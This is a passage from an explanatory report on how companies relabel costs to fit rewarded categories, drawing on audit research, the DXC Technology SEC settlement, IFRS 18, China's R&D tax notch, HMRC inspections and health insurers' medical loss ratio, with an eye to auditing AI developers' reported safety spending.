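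The same guidance is more lenient where the right answer is unclear. The PCAOB's factors include whether an error can be determined objectively or involves subjective allocation, and the SEC's staff write that leaving an item uncorrected may not make the records inaccurate if reasonable people could disagree about its treatment. People can often reasonably disagree about the purpose of a cost. A vague definition therefore helps a company, because the auditor will find it harder to prove an error and will give any error less weight.

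Companies have argued that an error in the cash flow statement, which divides cash flows into operating, investing and financing activities, is immaterial if it affects only classification. The SEC's Chief Accountant wrote in *The Statement of Cash Flows* (2023) that his staff did not find such arguments persuasive, because classification is the foundation of the cash flow statement. Still, in a significant majority of cash flow restatements, companies corrected earlier figures without calling the original error material. The staff's reasoning would apply at least as strongly to a safety share, which depends entirely on how costs are classified.

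### What auditors remember correcting

*Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) reports what auditors did in practice, based on a questionnaire given to 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 cases in which they believed a client was trying to manage earnings.

Auditors required an adjustment in 44% of the cases. They did not require one in another 21% because they believed the client had shown that it complied with accounting rules, or in 17% because they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong. The remaining 18% went uncorrected for other reasons, usually because the amount was immaterial. Auditors were more likely to require an adjustment when they considered the attempt material, when it raised the current year's income, or when the client was small.

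Managers were more likely to attempt earnings management by structuring transactions to fit the rule when the accounting standard was precise, and without structuring them when it was imprecise. Auditors were less likely to require adjustments for either kind of attempt. The agency's bill resembles the second kind, because the company only needs to read "closure cost" generously.

The 44% doesn't measure how often auditors correct classification shifting. The researchers' companion paper, *How Are Earnings Managed?* (2003), sorts the same 515 attempts by approach, mainly into the timing and measurement of expenses, revenue and business combinations, and reports how often each approach raised or lowered the current year's income. Moving the agency's bill to another category doesn't change income. If auditors concentrate on attempts that raise income, they might correct classification shifting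 less often, but the survey didn't test this. The survey also relies on auditors' memories and covers only attempts they noticed.

### Higher fees and later reports

Later researchers used published data to study how auditors respond to shifting. In *Auditors' Response to Classification Shifting*, Dao and Xu (2017) found that US companies with signs of shifting paid higher audit fees, waited longer for the auditor's report, and were more likely to receive a modified opinion, one that departs from the standard clean report. The results held when the researchers matched these companies with otherwise similar ones. Fees were also higher than their model of normal fees predicted.

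*Auditors' Responses to Classification Shifting* (Dao, Xu and Pham, 2022), a later version of the paper with a third author, also found that auditors were more likely to resign from companies that shifted costs. These companies were more likely to have misstatements in the same year and to announce restatements later, especially if they also managed earnings through real business activity. Shifting therefore seems to be a sign of wider reporting problems, which gives auditors good reason to be careful.

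Dao and Xu interpret the higher fees as a premium for risk and payment for extra work. Neither explanation shows that the auditor corrected the shifted costs. Researchers detect shifting in accounts published after the audit. If the invented company's auditor had made it move the agency's bill back, its published core earnings would be 15, and researchers would probably not count it among the companies that shift. If the method identifies companies correctly, those it finds are mostly ones whose shifting remained after the audit. Their auditors may have charged more and worked longer but still accepted the classification. A modified opinion may also concern something other than shifting, such as doubt about whether the company can stay in business.

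### Why the findings on auditor quality conflict

Usman, Ezeani and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of audit characteristics, audit fees on classification shifting*, found less shifting in German companies where audit fees were relatively high, where the audit committee met more often and where its members had financial expertise. Committee size made no difference. They studied 820 firm-years from 2010 to 2019, drawn from the 130 companies in the country's main share indices, excluding financial firms and utilities. They cite British research by Zalata and Roberts, who also found less shifting where audit committees met more often.

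The German and American results can both be true because audit fees reflect both effort and risk. Extra effort may remove shifting before the company publishes its accounts, but auditors also charge more when they expect trouble. High fees will therefore accompany less shifting if fees differ mainly because of effort, and more if they differ mainly because of risk. Neither study can separate the two using fees alone.

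Studies that measure quality by the type of auditor also disagree. Zhang applied the models of Fan and colleagues to US quarterly accounts from 1988 to 2007. Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US rules on financial reporting and auditing, auditors who specialised in a client's industry curbed shifting. The Big Four, the largest international accounting firms, also tended to restrain it at clients that were economically important to the local audit office. After the Act, however, Big Four, specialist and long-serving auditors tended to allow shifting at clients that brought the local office large revenues.

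Zhang reads this as substitution, in which companies turned to other methods once managing accruals became harder. An auditor who has just refused an aggressive estimate might also see a classification that leaves profit unchanged as an easy concession to an important client. The pattern in the data cannot show whether any auditor made such a concession.

*Factors affecting the choice of core earnings management tool* (Bansal, 2024) uses accounts from the two decades to March 2019 for companies listed on the Bombay Stock Exchange. Companies with Big Four auditors shifted fewer operating expenses into non-operating lines, but these auditors had less effect on the shifting of non-operating income, such as rent or dividends, into operating revenue. Bansal notes that Indian companies have to report revenue under only two aggregated headings, which leaves more room for such shifts. A study that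 looked only at expenses would have overstated the auditors' effect.

Companies choose their auditors, and a company with nothing to hide may prefer a strict one. Luo and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing each Chinese company's auditor with the one it would be expected to have. Companies shifted less when their auditor was of a higher tier than expected, and more when it was of a lower tier. The auditor's industry expertise explained part of the relationship. Even so, companies that pay for a better auditor than their peers may shift less because their managers are more careful.

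All these studies also rely on estimates of unexpected core earnings or revenue, so a formula that misjudges distressed companies could make those companies' auditors look lax. The evidence suggests that auditors can restrain shifting in some settings, but a prestigious firm or a large fee doesn't guarantee that they have.

### Records for a category that depends on purpose

To test the agency's bill, the auditor needs more than proof of payment. The company should have adopted a dated definition of a closure cost, with examples of borderline cases, before it incurred the cost. The person who commissioned the agency should have recorded the reason at the time, before anyone knew the year's results. The auditor can then check that reason against the contract and the finished letters or adverts.

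Staff time records need similar detail. An entry that reads "closure project, six hours" repeats the category, whereas "drafted letter to suppliers, six hours" describes a task that the auditor can classify independently. Auditors also can't independently classify computing jobs from a log that shows who used which chips but not what the work was for. The system should also record every change of label, including the old and new codes, the date, the person responsible and the reason.

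The auditor also needs access to costs outside the rewarded category. The auditor can sample the closure charge for advertising that doesn't belong there, and sample ordinary marketing to check whether the company left identical work there when moving it would have brought no benefit. Both sets of records have to add up to the company's total costs, or the company could leave out the items that would expose the inconsistency.

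Some costs will still have two purposes. The agency might have written one letter that told customers about the closure and advertised the spring range. Good records can show both purposes, but the definition has to settle where the cost goes. If it assigns every mixed cost to ordinary expenses, the auditor can check that the company followed the rule. A "main purpose" test requires the auditor to judge whether the manager's opinion is reasonable.

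## DXC Technology and an undefined cost category

DXC Technology, an American IT services company, spent years assigning expenses to a cost category that it had never defined for its staff. In March 2023 it agreed to pay $8 million to settle SEC charges that it had misclassified tens of millions of dollars of expenses and so overstated its adjusted profit. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of DXC Technology Company* (2023), describes internal decisions that published accounts cannot show.

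A company calculates adjusted profit by leaving some items of its choice out of the profit that accounting rules require it to report. American companies call this a non-GAAP measure. The invented company could add its closure charge back to its net income, and any marketing costs hidden in the charge would then raise its adjusted profit too.

DXC was formed in April 2017, when Computer Sciences Corporation merged with most of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's services business. It excluded "transaction, separation and integration-related" (TSI) costs from its adjusted figures. It told investors that these costs covered integration planning, financing and advisory fees for the merger and other acquisitions. In May 2018 it added the costs of separating its US public sector business to the category. DXC said the adjusted figures helped investors understand its core business, and its managers knew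 stock analysts based their estimates on them.

The SEC's findings cover the period from March 2018, the end of DXC's 2018 financial year, to December 2019, the end of the third quarter of its 2020 financial year. The order gives the overstatement of adjusted net income for three quarters.

| Quarter | Adjusted net income reported | Overstated by at least | Share of reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
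| July–September 2018 | $573 million | $29 million | 5.1% |
| January–March 2019 | $589 million | $30 million | 5.1% |
| April–June 2019 | $472 million | $24 million | 5.1% |

### How costs entered the category

DXC's business units proposed costs for the TSI category, and its financial planning team approved them. The units had an incentive to propose costs liberally, because approved costs were excluded from their internal results, which made the units look more profitable. The planning team didn't require them to document why a cost qualified, how it related to a merger project, or its expected size and duration. The team didn't consistently record its own reasons for approving costs either. As staff left, it became unclear who had approved some costs, when, or on what basis, and nobody reassessed approvals from year to year.

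DXC had no written guidance, so employees judged for themselves whether a cost was related to an actual or possible transaction. That test was much broader than the description DXC gave investors, and the company had no process for comparing the two.

After each quarter, the planning team sent the controller's group a spreadsheet with tens of thousands of TSI cost lines. The controller's group was responsible for approving the public figures, but it had little time and the spreadsheet lacked descriptions of the projects and costs. Some planning staff believed the controller's group decided which costs were appropriate, while the reviewers in that group believed the planning team had vetted the costs more thoroughly than it had.

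The largest single example in the order is a data centre move. Over six consecutive quarters, DXC classified as "integration" costs more than $38 million spent on closing an old CSC data centre and moving its operations to a nearby one from the Hewlett Packard side. But before the merger, the landlord had told CSC that it was redeveloping the property and would not renew the lease, so CSC would have had to pay for a move anyway. Because the move did combine two facilities of the merged company, the label looked right to a reviewer who considered only the work done. To reject it, the reviewer had to know about the lease and ask whether the company would have avoided the cost without the merger.

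By the April to June 2019 quarter, DXC was also using the category for some of the fees for its required annual audit, the cost of complying with a new accounting standard on leases, spending on possible business sales that never went through, and part of a legal settlement with an executive it had dismissed.

### Warnings from the controller's group

The assistant controller for external reporting questioned tens of millions of dollars of TSI costs in each quarter of the 2019 financial year that the order describes. While reviewing July to September 2018, the assistant controller emailed the controller to object to $19 million of internal labour and $5.2 million of tax expense, and asked for a breakdown by project. DXC published its results without providing one. The day before the company filed its quarterly report, the assistant controller wrote on an internal certification form that supporting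 documents were missing, but that this "would not impact GAAP numbers", which include the official profit.

According to the form, the controller had agreed to require a thorough review of the process. The next quarter, the assistant controller asked for the same information, again received no response, and noted that investors relied heavily on the adjusted figures. The assistant controller still certified the company's financial reporting.

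From the January to March 2019 quarter, DXC began its reviews earlier and the planning team answered questions faster, but some of the answers were wrong. For example, DXC had hired consultants to find research tax credits it could claim for years back to 2015. The planning team said the consultants were standardising the merged company's method for calculating the credits, which would have made the work part of the integration. The contract mentioned finding extra credits but not standardising a method.

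DXC was supposed to treat costs as ordinary expenses by default. In practice, a cost stayed in the TSI category once the planning team had approved it, and the assistant controller had to argue for its removal without the necessary records.

### Why the missing policy mattered legally

The controller's group at DXC had recognised that the company needed a policy on adjusted figures. It circulated many drafts during the 2018 financial year, including to the company's auditor, but neither the group nor the disclosure committee adopted one. Employees therefore had no agreed test to apply and no record of its use to show reviewers.

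The SEC treated this as a violation in its own right. US listed companies must maintain disclosure controls, which are procedures for recording, processing and reporting the information they have to publish. DXC had none that ensured its TSI costs matched their public description. The SEC also found that the company published misleading adjusted figures and violated two anti-fraud provisions for which negligence is enough. It did not find that anyone had deliberately misclassified costs.

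The order does not establish whether the errors were opportunistic. The business units stood to gain from interpreting the category broadly, but the SEC listed only costs that DXC had wrongly included in it. If employees had also left genuine merger costs in ordinary expenses, the SEC would have had little reason to mention it in an order about overstated profit. The case is better evidence of what happens when a rewarded category has no working definition than of employees' intentions.

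The SEC held DXC to the plain meaning of the company's own words, without needing an official definition of an integration cost. In the SEC's press release (2023), enforcement official Mark Cave said that companies choosing to report such figures "must accurately describe those metrics". This lets the SEC act when a company misdescribes a voluntary figure, but it also gives companies a reason to describe their figures loosely. If DXC had told investors that it excluded "costs related to the company's transformation", the SEC would have found it harder to show that the data centre move didn't belong in that category.

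The SEC based its finding of materiality on the figures' importance to investors, which DXC itself had acknowledged.

DXC settled without admitting or denying the findings. Besides paying the penalty, it agreed to adopt a policy and controls within 120 days. Staff who know both the SEC's requirements and the company's policy must now approve each type of excluded item and document the decision, and DXC must deal promptly with negative comments on certification forms. The SEC took into account that the company had cooperated and had replaced nearly all its senior executives and financial leaders from the period. In an emailed statement reported by CFO Dive, DXC called the case a resolved "legacy matter" about costs principally related to the 2017 merger, although the SEC had objected that some of the costs had nothing to do with that merger.

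### Operating profit as the default

DXC reported under American accounting rules. The International Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rules for companies in the European Union and many other countries, has responded to similar problems with a new standard. *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* requires companies to sort income and expenses into five categories: operating, investing, financing, income taxes and discontinued operations. The operating category includes everything that does not belong in the other four, even if an item is volatile or unlikely to recur, and companies must report the resulting operating profit.

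Under this standard, marketing and the cost of closing a factory are both operating expenses, so the invented company would have an operating profit of 5 wherever it put the advertising agency's bill. A manager could no longer raise operating profit by moving a cost from one category to the other, unless the closure was large enough to count as a discontinued operation.

Some of the people the IASB consulted wanted a narrower operating profit, closer to core earnings. In explaining its decision, the IASB said that a direct definition suitable for every company would be difficult, if not impossible, to write, and that its own earlier attempts had failed. It expected companies to need less judgement if they identified investing and financing items and left the rest in operating.

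The IASB also tried to define "unusual" income and expenses. Its draft covered items if a company could reasonably expect nothing similar in type and amount to occur for several years. Most of those consulted wanted a definition, but most also objected to the scope and subjectivity of this one. Alternatives did not resolve the disagreement, and the IASB gave up on defining the term. DXC's employees had to draw, without guidance, a boundary close to one that professional standard-setters could not agree on.

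Elsewhere, the IASB chose narrow tests to avoid similar arguments. A company can put the cost of buying or selling an investment in the investing category only if the cost is incremental and directly attributable to the deal. The IASB rejected a broader test covering all directly related expenses, partly because companies would have had to split the pay of employees who manage investments alongside other work. It also dropped a proposal to separate "integral" joint ventures from others after hearing that companies might apply the distinction opportunistically.

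### Adjusted profit in the audited notes

Companies can still publish adjusted profit under IFRS 18, but they have to explain it in their accounts. The standard calls such a figure a management-defined performance measure. This is a subtotal of income and expenses that a company uses in public communications, such as press releases, to give management's view of the whole business's performance. A company has to presume that any subtotal it uses publicly meets this definition unless it has evidence to the contrary. The standard exempts common subtotals such as gross profit.

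The company must explain in a single note to its accounts how it calculates each of these measures and why managers think it is useful. It must also define terms such as "non-recurring" and reconcile each measure with the closest subtotal that the standard specifies or requires. KPMG (2024) notes that this makes the measures part of the audited financial statements for the first time.

The invented company's reconciliation would look like this.

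| | Correct | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | 5 | 5 |
| Closure costs added back | 10 | 15 |
| **Adjusted operating profit** | **15** | **20** |

For each item it adds back, the company must also show how much came from each line of the income statement. If the agency's bill is still in selling expenses, the note will show that 5 of the closure costs came from that line, and a reader can ask why. But if the company has already moved the bill to a separate line for closure costs, the note will only show 15 from that line, and the auditor would have to find the bill in the company's records to detect the move.

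When a company adds a measure, stops using one or changes how it calculates one, it must explain the change, give its reasons and restate the previous year's figure where practicable. DXC's decision in May 2018 to include the costs of separating its public sector business would probably have required this treatment. But the rule depends on the company recognising that a change has happened. For two years, DXC kept the same published description of the category while employees put costs into it that didn't fit the description. A company in that position would have no change to report unless someone compared the description with the costs.

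### What companies can still choose

The IASB placed no specific restrictions on how a company calculates a management-defined measure, because it thought restrictions might prevent companies from giving investors useful information. The measure has to represent faithfully what the company says it does, but it doesn't have to be a good measure of performance. A company could define "transformation costs" broadly, explain the definition clearly and exclude those costs from the measure every year.

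Cooper (2026), in *IFRS 18 MPMs*, identifies six kinds of adjustment that these measures may contain. Only one matches what he thinks many investors expect. The kind furthest from that expectation is hypothetical amounts for events that never happened, which the committee that interprets the standards recently addressed in a tentative decision.

Companies also have some choice about using the default category. EY (2026) describes a question to the same committee about currency gains and losses on loans between companies in the same group, where the loan's income and expenses cancel out in the group's accounts. The committee concluded that a company may put these gains and losses either in the operating category, which is the default, or in the same category as the loan's income and expenses.

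The rules for management-defined measures would not cover an AI developer's safety share. They exclude financial ratios, non-financial figures such as GPU-hours, totals made up only of expenses, and figures that a company gives only in speech or on social media. A developer that follows international standards could therefore publish its safety spending in a press release without reconciling it to its accounts.

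### Status in 2026

The IASB issued IFRS 18 in April 2024. Companies must apply it to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027 and may adopt it earlier. The EU published its regulation adopting the standard on 16 February 2026, according to Germany's accounting standards committee, the DRSC (2026), and kept the same start date (XBRL International, *EU officially adopts IFRS 18*, 2026). In October the European Central Bank let institutions choose between the old standard, IAS 1, and IFRS 18 for reporting during the 2027 transition (Jha, *ECB permits IAS 1 or IFRS 18 reporting during 2027 transition*, 2026).

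A company that reports by calendar year and does not adopt IFRS 18 early will publish its first annual accounts under the standard in 2028. It will have to restate its 2026 figures and reconcile each line of its 2026 income statement with the version it published under the old standard. Researchers cannot test whether IFRS 18 reduces classification shifting or moves more of it into adjusted profit until companies have applied the standard for several years.

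## Ordinary costs relabelled as research and development

China offered a tax cut to companies that reported spending more than a set share of their sales on research and development (R&D), and it changed that share in 2008. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used company tax returns to estimate how much of the reported R&D was real and how much was ordinary spending relabelled as R&D.

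The programme, InnoCom, gives qualifying companies a tax rate of 15%. The standard rate for Chinese-owned companies was 33% until the 2008 reform cut it to 25%. To qualify before the reform, every company had to report research of at least 5% of sales. The reform replaced this with thresholds of 6% for companies with sales under 50 million yuan, 4% for those with sales between 50 million and 200 million, and 3% for larger ones. The lower rate applies to all of a company's profit, which creates a jump in tax that economists call a notch. A large company that reports research of 2.9% of sales pays 25% on everything it earns, while one that reports 3% can pay 15%.

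Besides spending enough on research, companies had to apply, undergo a special audit, earn 60% of their sales from "high-tech" products and employ enough graduates and research staff. Some companies that met the research threshold still could not get the tax cut, or did not think it worth the trouble.

### Bunching at the thresholds

The tax returns cover about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011, and 8% of them reported any research. When Chen and his co-authors plotted the research shares for 2011, they found far more companies just above the thresholds than a smooth distribution would contain, a pattern known as bunching. Small companies clustered at 6%, medium ones at 4% and large ones at 3%, and no group clustered at another group's threshold.

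The bunching also changed with the 2008 reform. In 2006 and 2007, companies bunched only at the old threshold of 5%. Before 2008, large foreign-owned companies already had low tax rates and little need for the programme, and they showed no clear bunching. They began to bunch at 3% once the reform removed their privileges. It is hard to explain all of these patterns without the tax cut.

To estimate how much the programme raised reported research, the researchers first estimated how companies would have been distributed by research spending without it. They counted the companies at each spending level, fitted a smooth curve to the levels too far from the threshold for the programme to matter, and extended the curve across the range in between. If the curve predicts 100 companies just below the threshold and 80 just above, but the real counts are 65 and 115, the 35 missing below match the 35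 extra above, so about 35 companies moved. The method assumes that the distribution would otherwise have been smooth and that the programme affected only companies within that range.

On this basis, the programme raised average reported research in the affected range in 2011 by 10% for small companies, 17% for medium ones and 25% for large ones. The figure for medium companies is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. Many companies didn't respond to the programme. Even among large companies, at least half of those that could have moved up to the threshold stayed below it.

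Bunching shows that companies reported more research because of the tax cut, but a company can reach the threshold by hiring engineers or by relabelling existing costs.

### The drop in other administrative costs

Chinese accounting rules count research as a type of administrative expense, alongside office salaries, business travel and office equipment. A company that records a manager's travel as research therefore leaves its total administrative expenses unchanged. Inventing a research expense would be riskier, because the tax authority keeps records of the invoices between a company and its business partners. Tax officials and company executives told the researchers that putting real expenses in the wrong category was the most likely form of manipulation.

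Suppose a company has sales of 1,000 million yuan. Without the tax cut, it would spend 20 million on research and 60 million on other administration. To qualify, it has to report 30 million in research spending. The table shows three ways to reach that figure.

| Millions of yuan | No tax cut | Real research only | Relabelling only | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real research | 20 | 30 | 20 | 23 |
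| Reported research | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Other administrative costs, as reported | 60 | 60 | 50 | 53 |
| **Total administrative costs** | **80** | **90** | **80** | **83** |

If the company's pre-tax profit is 100 million, the lower rate saves it about 10 million a year, roughly enough to pay for the extra research in the second column of figures. Relabelling alone costs nothing up front but carries the greatest risk of punishment.

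The three cases can be distinguished by other administrative costs but not by reported research, which is 30 million in each. Other administrative costs stay at 60 million if the company expands its research, and otherwise fall by the amount it relabels.

Other administrative costs fell sharply at the thresholds, by 0.8% of sales for large companies, 1.3% for medium ones and 1.4% for small ones. For large companies, that is about 26% of the research spending they needed to report. Chen and colleagues found no systematic difference in these costs further from the thresholds, and no drop when they tested one size group at another's threshold. There was no sign that companies manipulated other types of expense. Nor did companies appear to understate their sales, which would also have raised research spending as a share of sales.

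This is stronger evidence than a model of expected core earnings can provide, because the law sets the threshold at which relabelling becomes profitable. Any other explanation would have to account for a sudden change at 3% for large companies and at 6% for small ones. But companies choose whether to join the programme, so those above a threshold may have had lower administrative costs to begin with than those below it. The researchers therefore did not treat the drop as a direct measure of relabelling.

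The drop could also have innocent causes. A company might cut its travel budget to pay for more engineers. Or the tax cut might prompt its accountants to find research that they had recorded as general administration, in which case the new label would be correct.

### How much of the research was real

To separate real research from relabelled costs, the researchers modelled the choice each company faces. It can stay below the threshold and pay the normal tax rate, or reach the threshold through real research, relabelling or both. Real research costs money now but makes the company more productive later. Relabelling saves that money but risks detection and a penalty.

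In the model, the expected cost of relabelling for each yuan of reported research is (e^(ηδ) − 1)/η, where δ is the share of reported research that is really something else and η determines how quickly the cost rises with that share. The researchers estimated η at about 6.8, which means the cost rises steeply. Relabelling 20% of reported research costs about three times as much as relabelling 10%, and relabelling 40% costs about 14 times as much.

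The researchers simulated 30,000 companies and looked for the values of η and four other parameters that best reproduced the real distribution of research spending, the higher productivity of companies above the threshold and the drop in administrative costs. That drop has by far the most influence on the estimate of η. The researchers used only large companies, which do more than 80% of the research.

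They estimated that, on average, 24.2% of the research reported by companies that joined the programme was relabelled. The share ranged from 4.3% for a company at the tenth percentile to 42.3% for one at the ninetieth. Companies with poor opportunities for research relabelled more, because real projects would have cost them more. Real research also rose, by 16.4% at the median company. The model also implies that doubling real research raises a company's productivity by 9%, which is within the range found in studies of other countries.

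The 24.2% is a share of all the research that these companies reported, including what they would have done anyway. Relabelling made up a much larger share of the increase. In the last column of the table, which is close to the study's estimates, real research rises by 15% and 23% of reported research is relabelled. Of the extra 10 million that the company reports, 7 million is relabelled and 3 million is real. This is a rough illustration, since the average relabelled share and the median rise in real research may describe different companies. But it suggests that judging the programme by the growth in reported research would have greatly overestimated its effect.

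The split depends on how one interprets the drop in administrative costs. When the researchers assumed that a quarter of the drop came from real changes in spending, relabelling appeared slightly more costly, but their other estimates barely changed. They did not report what would happen if most of the drop were real, which would presumably leave much less relabelling to explain. Their results also held when they used a different formula for the cost of relabelling and when they let the difficulty of applying vary with a company's productivity.

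Relabelling can also make research look less useful than it is. If a quarter of a company's research budget actually goes to travel and office salaries, the budget will seem to produce disappointing results. The researchers argue that this explains why reported research spending in China appeared to yield such low returns.

### Why a reward can increase both

The tax cut gives a company below the threshold a reason both to do real research and to relabel ordinary costs as research, even though doing more of one means it needs less of the other to reach the threshold.

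In the example, a third of the company's reported research spending is false if it relies on relabelling alone. If it spends another 3 million on real research, the false share falls to 23%, and the relabelled part becomes safer to claim because its expected cost under the model's formula falls by more than half. The company also keeps more of any future profit from its research, because it pays a lower tax rate.

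In simulations, deeper tax cuts led companies to do more real research, but relabelled costs also made up a larger share of the research spending they reported. With the threshold at 6%, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% raised the relabelled share by almost 10 percentage points. Deeper cuts also attracted less productive companies and companies that found it harder to expand their research.

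Chen and colleagues also compared China's InnoCom programme with an ordinary tax credit, which pays companies for each extra unit of research. They measured the ratio of the tax revenue the government gives up to the real research it gains. The ratio was about 2.5 for InnoCom. For a credit modelled on the American one, it would be about 0.15 if no companies relabelled costs, but 4.13 if they relabelled as much as they did under InnoCom. The two policies would have the same ratio if relabelling under the credit were held to about 14% of reported research.

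The researchers think a credit would be harder to police because every company that does research can claim it, whereas InnoCom lets inspectors concentrate on the companies that apply. This advantage depends on inspectors enforcing the threshold, since otherwise companies could relabel just enough spending to reach it.

Relabelling doesn't necessarily make the programme a bad policy. If research benefits only the company that does it, InnoCom slightly reduces welfare in the model, almost entirely because companies waste resources on certification and relabelling. If research also helps other companies as much as some studies suggest, the programme does more good than harm.

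### The American research credit

The American credit is harder to study. In the simplified form that Chen and colleagues used, it pays 20% of qualifying research spending above a base amount, which typically depends on the company's own past research. Because the base differs between companies, there is no common threshold at which to look for bunching. A rule that sets the same minimum share for every company, like the one for American health insurers, does create one.

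Detecting bunching also requires many reports. The Chinese tax returns included about 98,000 annual reports of research spending, enough to draw a distribution and see where it was distorted. A handful of AI developers would produce too few reports for this, even if a law required each of them to spend a minimum share on safety. A developer that reported a share just above the minimum might have relabelled some costs or might have budgeted to comply.

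*Limits of tax regulation* (2019), by Laplante, Skaife and colleagues, is about "strategic R&D classification" under the American R&D tax credit. The concern is that companies exploit ambiguous tax rules to classify indirect costs as research. An indirect cost is one that supports several activities, such as the rent on a building that houses both a laboratory and a sales team. The company has to decide how much of the rent belongs to the laboratory, and the credit gives it a reason to choose a high figure.

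A company that reports a high figure may still be reporting honestly. It might have worked out the laboratory's share of the rent only once the credit made this worthwhile. The credit may also change what kind of research companies do. The economist Nirupama Rao estimated that when tax breaks reduced the cost of research by 10%, the average company's ratio of research spending to sales rose by 19.8% in the short run. Most of the increase was in wages and supplies. In a smaller sample, companies responded largely by raising the spending that qualifies for the credit. The totals alone don't show whether they moved money from research that didn't qualify to research that did, or found ways to fit existing costs into the legal definition.

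Companies may also have non-tax reasons to relabel costs as research. Shen (2013) points out that investors value a company's research spending more highly than its other operating expenses, so a manager could impress them by describing a marketing project as product development. Both costs are ordinary operating expenses, so the change would leave core earnings the same and McVay's method would not detect it. Shen also gives reasons why companies might not do this, including regulators' close scrutiny of research claims on tax returns.

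In their review *Firms' real and reporting responses to taxation*, Lester and Olbert (2025) give the relabelling of expenses as research as an example of a "reporting response", as opposed to a real one. They warn that the two are hard to separate, partly because how a company measures its spending can influence what it does next. They also note that most companies don't publicly disclose their research spending. Researchers can use patents instead, but patents miss anything a company keeps secret.

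The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* gives estimates that the credit increases research investment by between 8.6% and 34.3%, compared with letting companies deduct the cost immediately. Any estimate based on reported spending will be too high if some of the extra spending was only relabelled.

### Random inspections in Britain

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), has investigated the problem by inspecting individual companies' claims for tax relief on research spending. The cost of this relief rose from £3 billion in 2014–15 to £7.5 billion in 2022–23. HMRC assesses the risk of every claim, but it acknowledged in an earlier report that it can examine only a limited number in detail. Claims that inspectors choose because they look suspicious are unrepresentative of the rest, so HMRC began to inspect a random sample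 of claims from small and medium-sized companies.

According to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, HMRC had estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6% of research and development tax relief in 2020–21. After the first random inspections, HMRC raised the estimate to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion.

HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) describes the second round, which covered claims from 2021–22. Inspectors found that 49% of claims were correct. In another 21%, the company had done some research but claimed too much. The remaining 30% involved no qualifying research.

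| Claims by small and medium-sized companies | Correct | No qualifying research | Share of value wrongly claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49% | 30% | 25% |
| Research spending of £1 million or more | 75% | 6% | 12% |
| First-time claimants | 41% | 46% | 64% |
| Manufacturing | 52% | 26% | 15% |
| Accommodation and catering | 16% | 57% | 91% |

The figures for particular groups are less certain than the overall ones because they rest on fewer inspections, but the differences are large. A statistical model like the one in the Chinese study can estimate that a quarter of reported research is relabelled, but it can't show whether a particular company's claim is exaggerated or entirely false. An inspector can find that out by asking what the company was trying to discover.

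Inspection can also show how a false claim came about. HMRC gives an illustrative case in which an agent persuades a small restaurant business to claim for developing recipes. The business receives £4,000 in relief and pays the agent £1,600 of it. A year later, HMRC rejects the claim, and the business has to repay the full £4,000 with interest. The owner may believe that a new recipe counts as research, while the agent profits from a broad interpretation. About half of the companies in the random sample used a specialist agent, and 28% of the value those companies claimed was wrong, compared with 21% for the rest.

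HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of the cases it examined. It attributes most of the problem to other behaviour, ranging from honest mistakes to a failure to take reasonable care. This fits with what happened at DXC, where employees put costs into a rewarded category that nobody had defined for them. But HMRC's results classify claims only as correct or excessive. They don't show how much genuine research went unclaimed, so they can't establish whether honest mistakes led companies to claim too little as often as too much.

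Not all of the errors are relabelling, either. A company might describe its research correctly but miscalculate the relief. But HMRC lists spending on activities that don't qualify among common errors, and the 30% of claims with no qualifying research clearly involved costs that belonged elsewhere.

Inspectors can be wrong too. In 2023–24, claimants asked HMRC to review 822 of its decisions on research relief. It completed 251 reviews, upholding the original decision in 214, changing it in 33 and cancelling it in fewer than five. The reviews cover ordinary checks as well as any random ones. The reviewers were HMRC staff, but they were independent of the original decision-makers. HMRC and the claimant reached agreement in 89% of settled checks, but a small company might agree because it can't afford to argue.

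Random selection matters because inspectors who target risky claims should find more errors. In 2023–24, 77% of ordinary checks led to a correction, compared with 51% of claims in the random sample two years earlier. The higher figure therefore does not mean that claims were getting worse.

Since August 2023, HMRC has required companies to send extra information with each claim, which around half had not done before. It also increased its research compliance staff from about 100 people in 2020–21 to more than 500. The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021–22 to 65,690 for 2022–23. The value of claims fell most among those for less than £20,000 of spending and in sectors such as hospitality and entertainment, where HMRC would not expect much research, so the new rules probably discouraged many bad claims. They may also have put off some small companies with good ones.

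The estimated rate of error and fraud in research relief has also fallen. HMRC initially projected 13.3% for 2022–23, but the National Audit Office, which audits the British government's accounts, reports a revised estimate of 9.9%, or £759 million. For 2024–25, HMRC's estimate was 5.9%, or £481 million, according to the tax website Ross Martin. The head of the audit office still qualified his opinion on HMRC's 2025–26 accounts because of the level of error and fraud in the relief.

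Even a perfect inspection would not show how much research the tax relief caused, which the Chinese study measured. An inspector can confirm that a company employed 20 engineers on a genuine research project, but the company might have employed all 20 without the relief. Measuring the relief's effect requires a comparison with companies that had less to gain from it.

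## Health insurers and the minimum share spent on care

Since 2011, US law has required health insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums on care. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 set the minimum at 80% for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and at 85% for those sold to large employers. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. A legal minimum for an AI developer's safety share would work similarly.

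The regulated figure is called the medical loss ratio, "loss" being the industry's word for claims it has to pay. Davenport, in *Questionable Quality Improvement Expenses Drive Proposed Changes to Medical Loss Ratio Reporting*, gives the formula in words:

Medical loss ratio = (medical claims + quality improvement spending) ÷ (premiums − certain taxes and fees)

Quality improvement includes work such as helping patients manage a chronic disease. The ratio's numerator excludes salaries for other work, advertising, sales commissions and profit. Insurers calculate the ratio separately for each state and market, and rebates depend on a three-year average. The rule does not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, an arrangement that covers almost two-thirds of insured workers.

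### What two points are worth

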